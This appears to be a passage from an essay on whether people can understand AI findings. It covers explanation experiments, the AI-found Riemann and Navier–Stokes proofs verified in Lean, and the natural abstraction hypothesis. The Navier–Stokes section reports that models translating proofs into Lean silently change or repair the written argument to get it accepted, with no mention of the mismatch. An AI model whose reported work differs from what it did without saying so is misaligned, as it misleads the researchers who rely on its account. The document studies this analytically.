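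The group without an explanation needs the same practice and feedback as the others. Otherwise, a gain could come from practice alone or from an easier second set of questions. Either could have produced the gain when four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts. The conscripts in the Go study are a good control for access to a program, but they missed both the practice and the analysis, so we cannot tell from them which of the two helped.

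An explanation known to be wrong tests the experiment as well as the reader. If people do equally well with the true text and the false one, then either they are not using the text or the questions are too easy. For a machine-unique concept, nobody may know the true explanation, but a false one is easy to get. Researchers can pair the example positions for one of AlphaZero's concepts with the explanation of another. (They should tell the participants afterwards.)

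Testing readers some weeks later distinguishes learning from holding a text in mind. The delay matters most where readers can succeed by following instructions, as the students did on chess puzzles with o3's advice in front of them. Readers should take the later test without the text, and it should use new cases because they may remember the old answers.

Testers can also ask readers to apply what they have learned to a related system, which can identify those who have learned a rule but not where it stops applying. In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) studied people who learned how one AI system made its predictions and then had to understand a second. For example, the first system might predict heart disease and the second diabetes. Body mass index may count equally in both, while chest pain counts for more in heart disease, so a reader who carries over every rule will predictably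 give chest pain too much weight for diabetes. People understood the second system best when the explanation spelled out how its factors related to those of the first, though this took more mental effort.

Finally, the test has to be large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, each group must give about

7.85 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

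answers. This assumes that the answers are independent, so a study in which each person answers many questions needs more. The four grandmasters gave about 50 in each phase.

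## Can people come to understand proofs that AI systems found?

A reader who is puzzled by an AI system's finding usually doubts both the finding and their own understanding of it. In mathematics, a computer can remove the first doubt by checking a proof step by step if it is written in the programming language Lean. If the proof passes, any remaining difficulty lies in understanding it.

A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof and accepts it only if it follows from a few axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Lean cannot check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the one mathematicians care about, so people still have to read that statement.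 For a famous problem, the statement may be only a few lines long, even if the proof runs to millions.

Checking a proof is different from understanding it, even in simple cases. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². One way to prove this is to check that it holds for *n* = 1, and that adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, turns *n*² into (*n* + 1)². Another is to arrange dots in a square, so that each new odd number forms an L-shaped border around the previous square. Both proofs are correct, but someone who has seen the picture can easily guess that a cube built up the same way also follows a pattern, with layers of 1, 7 and 19 small cubes adding up to 27, or 3³.

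In *Understanding Proofs* (2008), the logician Jeremy Avigad treats understanding as a collection of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in a step when a sceptic asks, outline the argument, separate the new ideas from the routine work, say where the argument depends on each assumption, and adapt it to a related problem. On this account, a mathematician can partly understand a proof, and others can test how much they understand.

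### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below a given number. That error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that this real part is always ½, which would keep the error as small as possible.

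Alpöge published the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, without a paper, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. They had first checked that it proved the right statement, which experts had already reviewed for Mathlib.

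Even Alpöge, who claims to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, could not explain all of the claimed proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he admits he is not yet an expert in the parts that Claude worked out. He had based his account of those parts on a machine-written summary, and warned that it "might make zero sense". He also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, but later said that figure was a joke. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he concedes that the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

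The general plan goes back to a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov's method puts an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by building a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most ten solutions.

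Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of the derivative. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the substitute as a long chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested the chain's length.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the central ideas is a conflict between divisibility and size. In its simplest form, a positive whole number divisible by 2²⁰ must be at least 1,048,576, so a non-negative number below a million that is divisible by 2²⁰ must be zero.

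Someone who knows this much has an outline but couldn't fill in a single step. Specialists can do better, but on 2 December 2026 International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* quoted the Oxford number theorist James Maynard as saying that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

### A paper that did not help

The Navier–Stokes problem concerns the equations that engineers use for flowing fluids. It asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a 166-page paper proving that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

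OpenAI also described a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches out like spaghetti and speeds up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equations grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth. This description is a good outline, but it doesn't explain why the terms cancel.

The paper was supposed to explain that. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Maynard says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, complains that it doesn't indicate which parts are important and which are routine. Both believe the result. The paper is 166 pages long, which is not unusual for a major theorem, so length cannot be the main problem.

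On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They had published a result on a related fluid problem in September, with a good deal of help from AI. Buckmaster told NPR that OpenAI's paper was terribly written. He said their own September paper was rushed and not very well written either, but that its introduction at least contained the key ideas.

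A mathematician struggling with OpenAI's paper cannot rely on the Lean code to guarantee every lemma in it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared parts of the paper and the code and found different statements with different proofs.

They first show how this can happen with a small example. The expression *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof of this that factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the true value is 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the proof even though the original was wrong.

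The differences in OpenAI's work are subtler. One lemma concerns the equation *N*φ = *F* on a square whose opposite edges are joined, where *N* is a derivative in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ using the first *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5.

Both versions can be right. *F* can be written as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*. A limit on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* keeps the size of the wave for *k* to at most about 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). Solving for φ multiplies this by at most about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by at most about |*k*|^*m*, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. Roughly *r* of the pairs lie at a distance of about *r* from the origin, so the total is comparable to the sum of *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, and its sum, with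 1/|*k*|⁴, is also finite. Its lemma is weaker, but the whole proof compiles, so the final theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger one.

The other mismatch affects the argument itself. To bound the pressure, the paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by working in a setting where the operator is easier to control, and it gets a different bound. GPT-6 Astra may have done this because it would otherwise have had to prove the cited theorem in Lean first. When Bastounis and colleagues asked the model about these two passages, it identified each mismatch in just over three minutes.

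They trace such mismatches to how success is defined. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. This procedure does not compare the two arguments. If the written proof contains an error, departing from it can even help the system produce a proof that Lean accepts. The reconstruction score for natural language autoencoders can likewise fail to detect a false clause.

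Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the translation failed, but the paper and the Lean code may both be correct. Still, Lean has verified only the theorem, not the paper's own lemmas, so someone learning from the paper who gets stuck on a lemma has to consider that it might be false.

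Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Translation is this hard because the meaning of a mathematical expression can depend on a question no algorithm can answer. But this result is about the hardest possible texts. For an ordinary lemma, people can compare the two versions, as the researchers did, though they found the work delicate and slow.

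### From 49 pages to half a page

Some AI-found proofs have been much easier to understand. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) compares the strip that contains the zeros to a road with eight equal lanes. The full hypothesis is that every zero lies on the centre line, while OpenAI's model proved the weaker claim that the two outer lanes are empty. Until then, mathematicians had known only of an empty margin that narrows further along the road.

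The paper was 49 pages long. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, complained that OpenAI's papers on the subject were horribly written and that any journal would reject them at once. A few weeks later, according to Superinteressante, he had summarised the argument in half a page. Readers presumably need most of what a specialist in the field knows to follow that summary. But to write it, he had to separate the main idea from the routine work, which is one of the abilities on Avigad's list.

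A follow-up paper, *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), reorganises the original argument into two stages. The first shows that no zero has a real part above 11/12, and the second lowers this bound to 7/8. The paper then improves the bound further and works out the best one its version of the method can give. Another follow-up, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using $\mathbb Q[i]$* (2026), gives a proof that uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are fractions. Its author had the idea, a GPT model wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

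Before 2026, an improvement of this kind would have been good evidence that someone understood the original. It is weaker evidence now because a model may have done much of the work. The second paper provides stronger evidence, since a person saw how to adapt the argument before the model filled in the details.

Two other cases also suggest that people can come to understand such proofs. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. It started from a highly symmetrical grid in many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and commented on the proof. Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians OpenAI had consulted, then improved the construction, according to Scientific American's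 *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. An AI-found proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, followed in November. Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, wrote that month that experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

These successes come from favourable cases, in which the proofs were short enough for a few specialists to get through and the specialists had a strong reason to try. In August, by contrast, the French number theorist Youness Lamzouri gave up after two hours on a paper Claude had written about a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. He was convinced that it contained something worthwhile but found it too complicated.

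### Using AI to shorten and explain

Mathematicians and programmers have used AI systems on the Riemann proof from the first days. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof's code. The rest builds the tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. A specialist who already knows these theories has much less to learn than you would expect from the line count. But when the volunteers deleted code that the theorem never used, they could remove only about 8%, and their shortened version didn't compile.

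On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions, which they had made with Claude.

| Version | Lines of code | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 801 |
| Compact | about 76,000 | 792 |

Sernau described part of the method. Definitions in the original proof were nested inside one another across many files, which hid repeated or unnecessary steps. The team replaced the definitions with what they stood for, simplified the long proof that resulted, and then put definitions back in. Some sections needed entirely new arguments.

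The short versions therefore prove the same theorems using partly different arguments. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, because Lean checks each version separately, but it would matter to someone who wants to know how Claude found the proof.

This automatic check gives mathematicians a great advantage over people who translate activations or chess concepts. They can let an AI system rewrite a proof freely and find out within hours whether the new version still works. But the check covers only the code. ITHome reports that Claude wrote both the code and the documentation for the new versions, and that no mathematician had read them through.

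Several people have tried the next step, translating the proof from Lean into English. Rubinstein wrote a guide with help from Claude and two other AI tools. In its 265-page second version, from 22 November, a central step still rests on 13 assumptions that the guide doesn't prove. Root.cz mentions two more accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written with substantial AI help and neither with a complete independent review. In early December, a team at the University of Zagreb under Siniša Slijepčević presented another account. According to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, they used their own AI platform, Aleph, and took only a few days. Slijepčević says they gave the proof a much clearer logical structure.

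These accounts may well help, but they can be produced quickly and still be inaccurate. Bastounis and colleagues warn that translating a Lean proof back into English creates the same problem in reverse, because someone has to check that the English describes the argument in the code. An author could partly check this by giving each lemma, exactly as it stands in English, to an AI system that has not seen the original code and asking it to prove the lemma in Lean. If the system repeatedly failed, the author would have reason to recheck that lemma. The system could still repair a bad argument without mentioning it, so people would also have to compare the reasoning.

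Some mathematicians use AI as a tutor instead. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model to explain the new ideas and overall picture of an AI-written paper rather than reading it directly, then tries to work out the details alone. This is sensible, because working out the details would expose many errors in the explanation and gaps in Kerr's own understanding. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used a chatbot to discuss a counterexample that Alpöge and Claude had found to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and to check some of the calculations. These are individual reports, and nobody seems to have tested whether mathematicians learn a new proof better this way than by reading it. A trial could put a false step in some explanations and record who notices.

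### Bad writing or too much mathematics?

For about a year and a half before Alpöge's announcement, interviewers asked mathematicians how they would feel about a Lean-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers.

Daniel Litt, of the University of Toronto, gave two reasons why people might not understand a proof that an AI system found. The explanation might be poor, or the proof might be too complicated for a person to get through in a lifetime. If the explanation were poor, Litt expected many mathematicians to work on it, with help from AI. If the proof were too complicated, it would make them more confident of something they already believed, but would otherwise change their lives very little.

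Poor explanation accounts for much of the trouble so far. It was clearly a large part of the problem with the 49-page paper, which an expert could reduce to half a page. The Riemann code has also shrunk by more than 99%, although this came partly from new arguments. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, expects a readable version to take under 10,000 pages, possibly under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Rubinstein's outline uses objects that number theorists know well, such as elliptic curves and theta functions, so people may not need new concepts to follow it.

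Some difficulty may remain after the rewriting. Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician who looked at the code, commented that it seemed to contain practically all the number theory of the past 50 years. Tao gives the four-colour theorem as an example of a stubborn case. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Its proof relies on a computer to check a huge number of cases, and Tao points out that mathematicians still have no conceptually clear proof, so a theorem that is short to state may not have a short explanation.

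Even a well-written machine proof may lack what Tao calls the "penumbra", the additional insight that mathematicians gain while working on a problem and that usually accompanies a human proof. They gradually learn why some approaches fail, and this shapes what they emphasise when they write. Tao divides mathematical work into finding a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. AI and Lean speed up the first two stages but can't complete the other three on their own. If proofs arrive faster than people can digest them, the result is what Tao calls "proof indigestion". OpenAI's release of several hundred results in one day shows how quickly a backlog could form.

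Some of the missing insight may be in the machines' records. OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while they worked on Navier–Stokes, and those messages probably include many failed attempts. An AI translator could search them for approaches that seemed promising and explain where they failed. That would give readers more of what Tao misses than another polished version of the final argument would, though the translator might invent a tidy history of the search.

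Adam Brown, a researcher at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI systems will eventually explain proofs better than people do, as well as finding them. Brown bases this on experience with language models, which patiently explain things that even an expert may not know. The hope is reasonable, but most such explanations draw on existing books and papers. For a new proof, a model has to work out what matters without such sources, and readers may feel they understand the proof when they do not. The first AI-assisted accounts of the Riemann proof, at over 1,000 pages, do not yet seem better than what a person would write, but they are only days old.

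Jordan Ellenberg, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said that he would not count a 20-billion-token Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That is fair if a proof has to show a person why something is true. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Radziwiłł makes the same complaint about Alpöge's proof, saying that mathematics is about asking why, and the proof doesn't explain that. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would still call the Riemann proof a major achievement if several independent checkers agreed it was correct, even if nobody understood it at first. Researchers could then study it piece by piece.

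De Moura's position fits the events of November better. Hundreds or perhaps thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis, and their results no longer depend on an unproved conjecture, whether or not anyone can explain the proof. But Ellenberg is right that this is not what most mathematicians hoped for. Saha makes the practical point that people who understand a proof can use its ideas to form new conjectures and open new areas.

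AI systems may extend a proof before most mathematicians understand it. According to Root.cz, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider family of functions on 29 November, while most number theorists were still trying to follow the original. The extension relies on three results assumed without proof in Lean, and others still have to check that these match the published theorems. If such extensions become common, new results built on a proof will be weak evidence that people understand it. A better test would be to ask a mathematician, at a blackboard and without a computer, where the argument would fail if one assumption were missing.

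## Do people and machines share enough concepts for translation?

The outline of the Riemann proof uses familiar mathematical objects. A finding built from unfamiliar concepts would be much harder to explain. How often AI systems will produce such findings depends on whether different learners studying the same world end up with roughly the same concepts.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks people and machines often share enough concepts for translation. His natural abstraction hypothesis, the subject of the LessWrong post *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, has three parts. The first is that most details of a physical system make no difference far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. The second is that people's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind, and the third is that many different kinds of learner will find the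 same summaries.

### One temperature for millions of molecules

Suppose a sealed box of gas has settled to an even temperature, and two small regions at opposite ends each contain a million molecules. A full description of one region needs six million numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. But collisions scramble these details, so someone who already knows the size of the box and the amount of gas can learn almost nothing about one region from the other except its temperature. *Natural latents the concepts* makes the same point about time, stating that the average energy of a gas summarises "all and only" what its present state reveals about its state much later.

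Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this into two conditions. Call the states of the two regions *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the summary Λ. The first condition, mediation, is that the regions are independent for anyone who knows the summary:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).

The second, redundancy, is that either region alone is enough to work out the summary:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

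A summary that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature comes very close to being one. The average energy of a million molecules gives the temperature to within about 0.08%, or a quarter of a degree at room temperature. With only six molecules in each region, the typical error would be about 100 degrees, so temperature would not meet the redundancy condition. Many useful concepts don't meet it either. A pupil's general ability may explain why marks in French and physics tend to go together, but neither mark alone is enough to determine that ability.

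Suppose Alice thinks in terms of temperature and Bob, who may be a machine, uses some other quantity. They make the same predictions about the two regions, and Bob's quantity also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can then calculate the temperature from Bob's quantity. Alice can find the temperature from either region alone, so the regions have it in common. Bob's quantity accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine the temperature. If Bob uses the molecules' average speed, for example, Alice can square it and multiply by a constant.

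They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might store the complete state of the left region, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice could then recover her concept only if the left region alone reveals it. Likewise, if Bob stored the right region instead, that region alone would have to reveal her concept.

The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The first batch nearly always shows which side will come up more often in the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair toss has one bit). It follows that someone who knows only the bias can name the side that comes up more often in a batch with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

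The theorem gives precise conditions under which translation has to be possible, but they don't cover machine-unique concepts, which matter most here. In that case the machine is Alice and people are Bob, so the guarantee requires people to predict the observations as well as the machine does. If they could, the theorem implies that they would already have the concept in some form. A machine that has found something new predicts better than people do, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The theorem also shows only that a formula for the translation exists, not that it is short or easy to find.

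The hypothesis also does not imply that every learner has every natural concept. Wentworth's example is islanders near the equator who never see snow. One commenter on the post points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and suggests that people may similarly lack concepts that an AI system will invent. That comparison is fairly encouraging, since children now learn about zero at school.

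### Do neural networks converge?

Evidence that different learners find the same summaries comes mostly from comparisons between neural networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It reports that as vision models and language models grow, they become more like each other in which things they treat as similar.

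In a typical test, researchers give 1,024 pictures to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each item, they list the ten other items that each model represents most similarly to it, and count how many are on both lists. Other measures compare the arrangement of all the items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that similarity scores can rise with model size even without any convergence. Larger models have longer activations, which produce more chance similarity on whole-arrangement measures. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 40 layers each have 1,600 pairs of layers, any of which could match by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, and counted only the similarity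 above what the shuffled pairs produced. With this correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one whole-arrangement measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how close.

Even that may be too generous. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so two models may both list the same car because there are few others. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the share of neighbours common to vision and language models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 35% and 62% in large collections. With more cars available, a vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in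 the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make. Longer captions increased the overlap between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) adds that untrained language models are more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612), which suggests that part of the similarity comes from their common design. However, Gröger and colleagues found that a network's size inflates some similarity measures, including this one, so these figures need the same correction.

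The best evidence on the other side comes from *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, in which Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to convert one model's embeddings into another's without ever showing it the same text in both forms. The models produce one embedding for a whole text instead of one for each token. The network learned to produce outputs that resembled the second model's real embeddings and could be converted back into the originals. On new texts of the kind it had trained on, the correct embedding was the closest match among 8,192 in 82 to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. On medical records, the rate ranged from 1% for one pair to 100% for some others.

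Translation would be very hard if the models had nothing in common. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends the claim to the human brain, but acknowledges that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that alignment weakens as the required agreement becomes stricter, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that different measures pick out different shared parts of the same two models.

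Similar structure may not mean similar content, either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If a state occurs when an animal sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a fox at dusk, does the state stand for "dog" or for "dog or fox at dusk"? Such questions could remain open even if two networks arranged their data in the same way.

The most important limit for translation is that these networks learned from human photographs and writing, so agreement on broad categories such as cars is little evidence about concepts that people lack. AlphaZero is a better test because it was trained without human games. Probes still found many human chess concepts in its activations, which helps a translator that needs familiar concepts to start from. But anything new is likely to be in the fine distinctions, where Koepke and colleagues found the least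 agreement.

### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes no sense to suppose that a set of concepts could be wholly untranslatable into our own. He equates having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so a wholly alien scheme would be a language in which many sentences are true but none can be translated. Davidson thinks we cannot understand truth in another language apart from translation. For example, an English speaker explains when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is a translation of the German. On his view, if we could translate none of a language's sentences, we could not make sense of the claim that many of them are true.

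Similarly, people credit the chess program AlphaZero with concepts because its moves make sense as attempts to win. If nobody could connect any of its activations with threats, captures or winning, there would be little reason to call them concepts.

Translation can still fail in part. Davidson held that people can make sense of local differences against a background of agreement, although he saw no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives a real example from the Caroline Islands of Micronesia, where traditional navigators tracked a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge. That interpretation was sensible but wrong, because the island was sometimes imaginary. The navigators, in turn, had great difficulty with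 maps drawn from above. The anthropologists could discover their mistake because both sides had the concepts of islands, stars and voyages.

Davidson's argument also concerns what makes sense in principle, not what a person can learn in a lifetime. Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that beings who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand general relativity, though it might still be true. People could be in the same position relative to a more capable mind. It is also unclear how far an argument about languages applies to activations, which are not sentences and assert nothing. Davidson gives good reason to expect that a translator can always make some progress, but not that it can complete the translation.

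### Concepts with no short description

A concept may be too complicated to describe briefly. Suppose concepts sort objects by ten yes-or-no features. The features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and each combination can fall inside or outside a concept, which makes 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts. With 26 letters and a space, there are only 27¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 characters, or about 2⁴⁷⁶. Nearly all the concepts therefore have no description that short. Coining new words does not solve this problem, because somebody still has to explain them.

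But nearly all of these concepts are also patternless lists, which a network could not learn from a sample because the sample would contain no information about the remaining cases. A concept that works in new positions must have some regularity. The real worry is that a regularity can be simple for a network that combines thousands of numbers and still take a very long description in English. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand, but they also say that the success of mechanistic interpretability depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

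A better translator can find a short description that others have missed, as happened when a specialist reduced the argument of a 49-page proof to half a page. But if even the shortest accurate description is long, a better translator cannot shorten it, and one that people reward for clarity may offer a simpler, false description instead. This danger motivates research on eliciting latent knowledge.

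### Concepts too demanding to use

A short description can still be useless if applying it takes too much calculation. Every beginner understands "White wins with best play", but nobody can work out whether it is true of a complicated chess position. Another concept might be a weighted sum of 200 measurements. At five seconds per measurement, a doctor would need about 17 minutes to calculate it for each patient, and would be unlikely to develop a feeling for which patients score highly.

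A better translator could help most here. It could group details into units, as the word "fork" lets a chess player treat three pieces as one pattern. It could spread the lessons over months, or divide a subject among specialists, as mathematicians do with very long proofs. It could also build a tool that does the arithmetic, though a doctor who reads the total off a screen uses the concept but may not grasp it.

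A partial understanding of a concept can also be useful. Wentworth notes that people can reason about a summary too large to hold in mind. For example, nobody can memorise the DNA sequences that trees have in common, but biologists can refer to them, estimate them and ask what they predict. People might understand some machine concepts in this way, knowing what a concept is for and when to trust it but leaving a computer to apply it.

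### Several explanations for one network

Even when an explanation is short and usable, others may fit equally well. For example, suppose a small network should output 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. It first computes *p* = 1 + A − B and *q* = 1 + B − A, then outputs 1 if either is greater than 1.

| A | B | *p* | *q* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
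| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher says that *p* detects "only A" and *q* detects "only B", each by rising to 2. Another says that *p* detects "only B" and *q* detects "only A", each by falling to 0. Both accounts fit every row, but an intervention that sets *p* to 0 while both inputs are off and *q* stays at 1 can decide between them. If the second account were right, the output would become 1, but it stays at 0 because neither number is greater than 1.

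More than one explanation of how a network works can pass an intervention test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on the same task and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 circuits (parts of the network that can do the whole task on their own), with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They then tried to match the steps of two candidate algorithms to neurons in the network. They found 159 matches that passed their intervention test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

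As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches that passed the intervention test rose from 8 to 3,700. Favoring simpler explanations did not narrow them to one.

These networks and their task are tiny, and many of the explanations must overlap heavily. Networks trained on several tasks at once allowed fewer explanations, which gives some hope for large models that use their neurons for many purposes. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits, and they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

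When several accounts of what a network has learned fit the evidence, the reader's purpose determines whether the choice between them matters. Physicists can use either the Lagrangian or the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics to make predictions, because the two describe the world in different terms and give the same results. However, someone who wants to repair a network or learn what it found needs to know which account is right. Better writing cannot settle that, but a better translator could help by presenting the accounts side by side and proposing an experiment for which they predict different results.

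### Are machine concepts becoming opaque?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim predict that superhuman systems will widen the gap between human and machine concepts, and reject the idea that the two will merge as models grow. They cite adversarial examples, in which small changes to an input make a network give a very different answer for no reason people can see. They also cite prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response, and the success of systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

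Adversarial examples are good evidence that networks respond to patterns people ignore. But a pattern that leads a model to a wrong answer may be a fault rather than a concept worth learning. Superhuman results may also come partly from computing power rather than from unfamiliar concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add that, by definition, people do not yet know how to do what they can't do. That is true of every skill people haven't learned, so it does not show that teaching them will fail.

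*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, lists "epistemic opacity" among the shortcomings of current systems. But a result may involve only familiar concepts even if nobody can follow how the system reached it, as the outline of the Riemann proof suggests.

Eight years after a network learned to tell men's retinas from women's, the signs that researchers have named still don't fully explain its accuracy. The rest could come from one feature that nobody has thought of, or from hundreds of faint ones that no doctor could add up. A translator could probably convey the single feature but not the hundreds, and the network's accuracy alone doesn't reveal which it uses.

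### Observations that would favour each side

If the world favours certain summaries, programs that learned separately should share even their unfamiliar concepts. Researchers could train two chess programs of different designs without human games, extract new concept vectors from each, and check whether the vectors pick out the same positions. The results would support the optimists if the agreement held up as researchers added positions, and the pessimists if it faded, as it did between pictures and captions.

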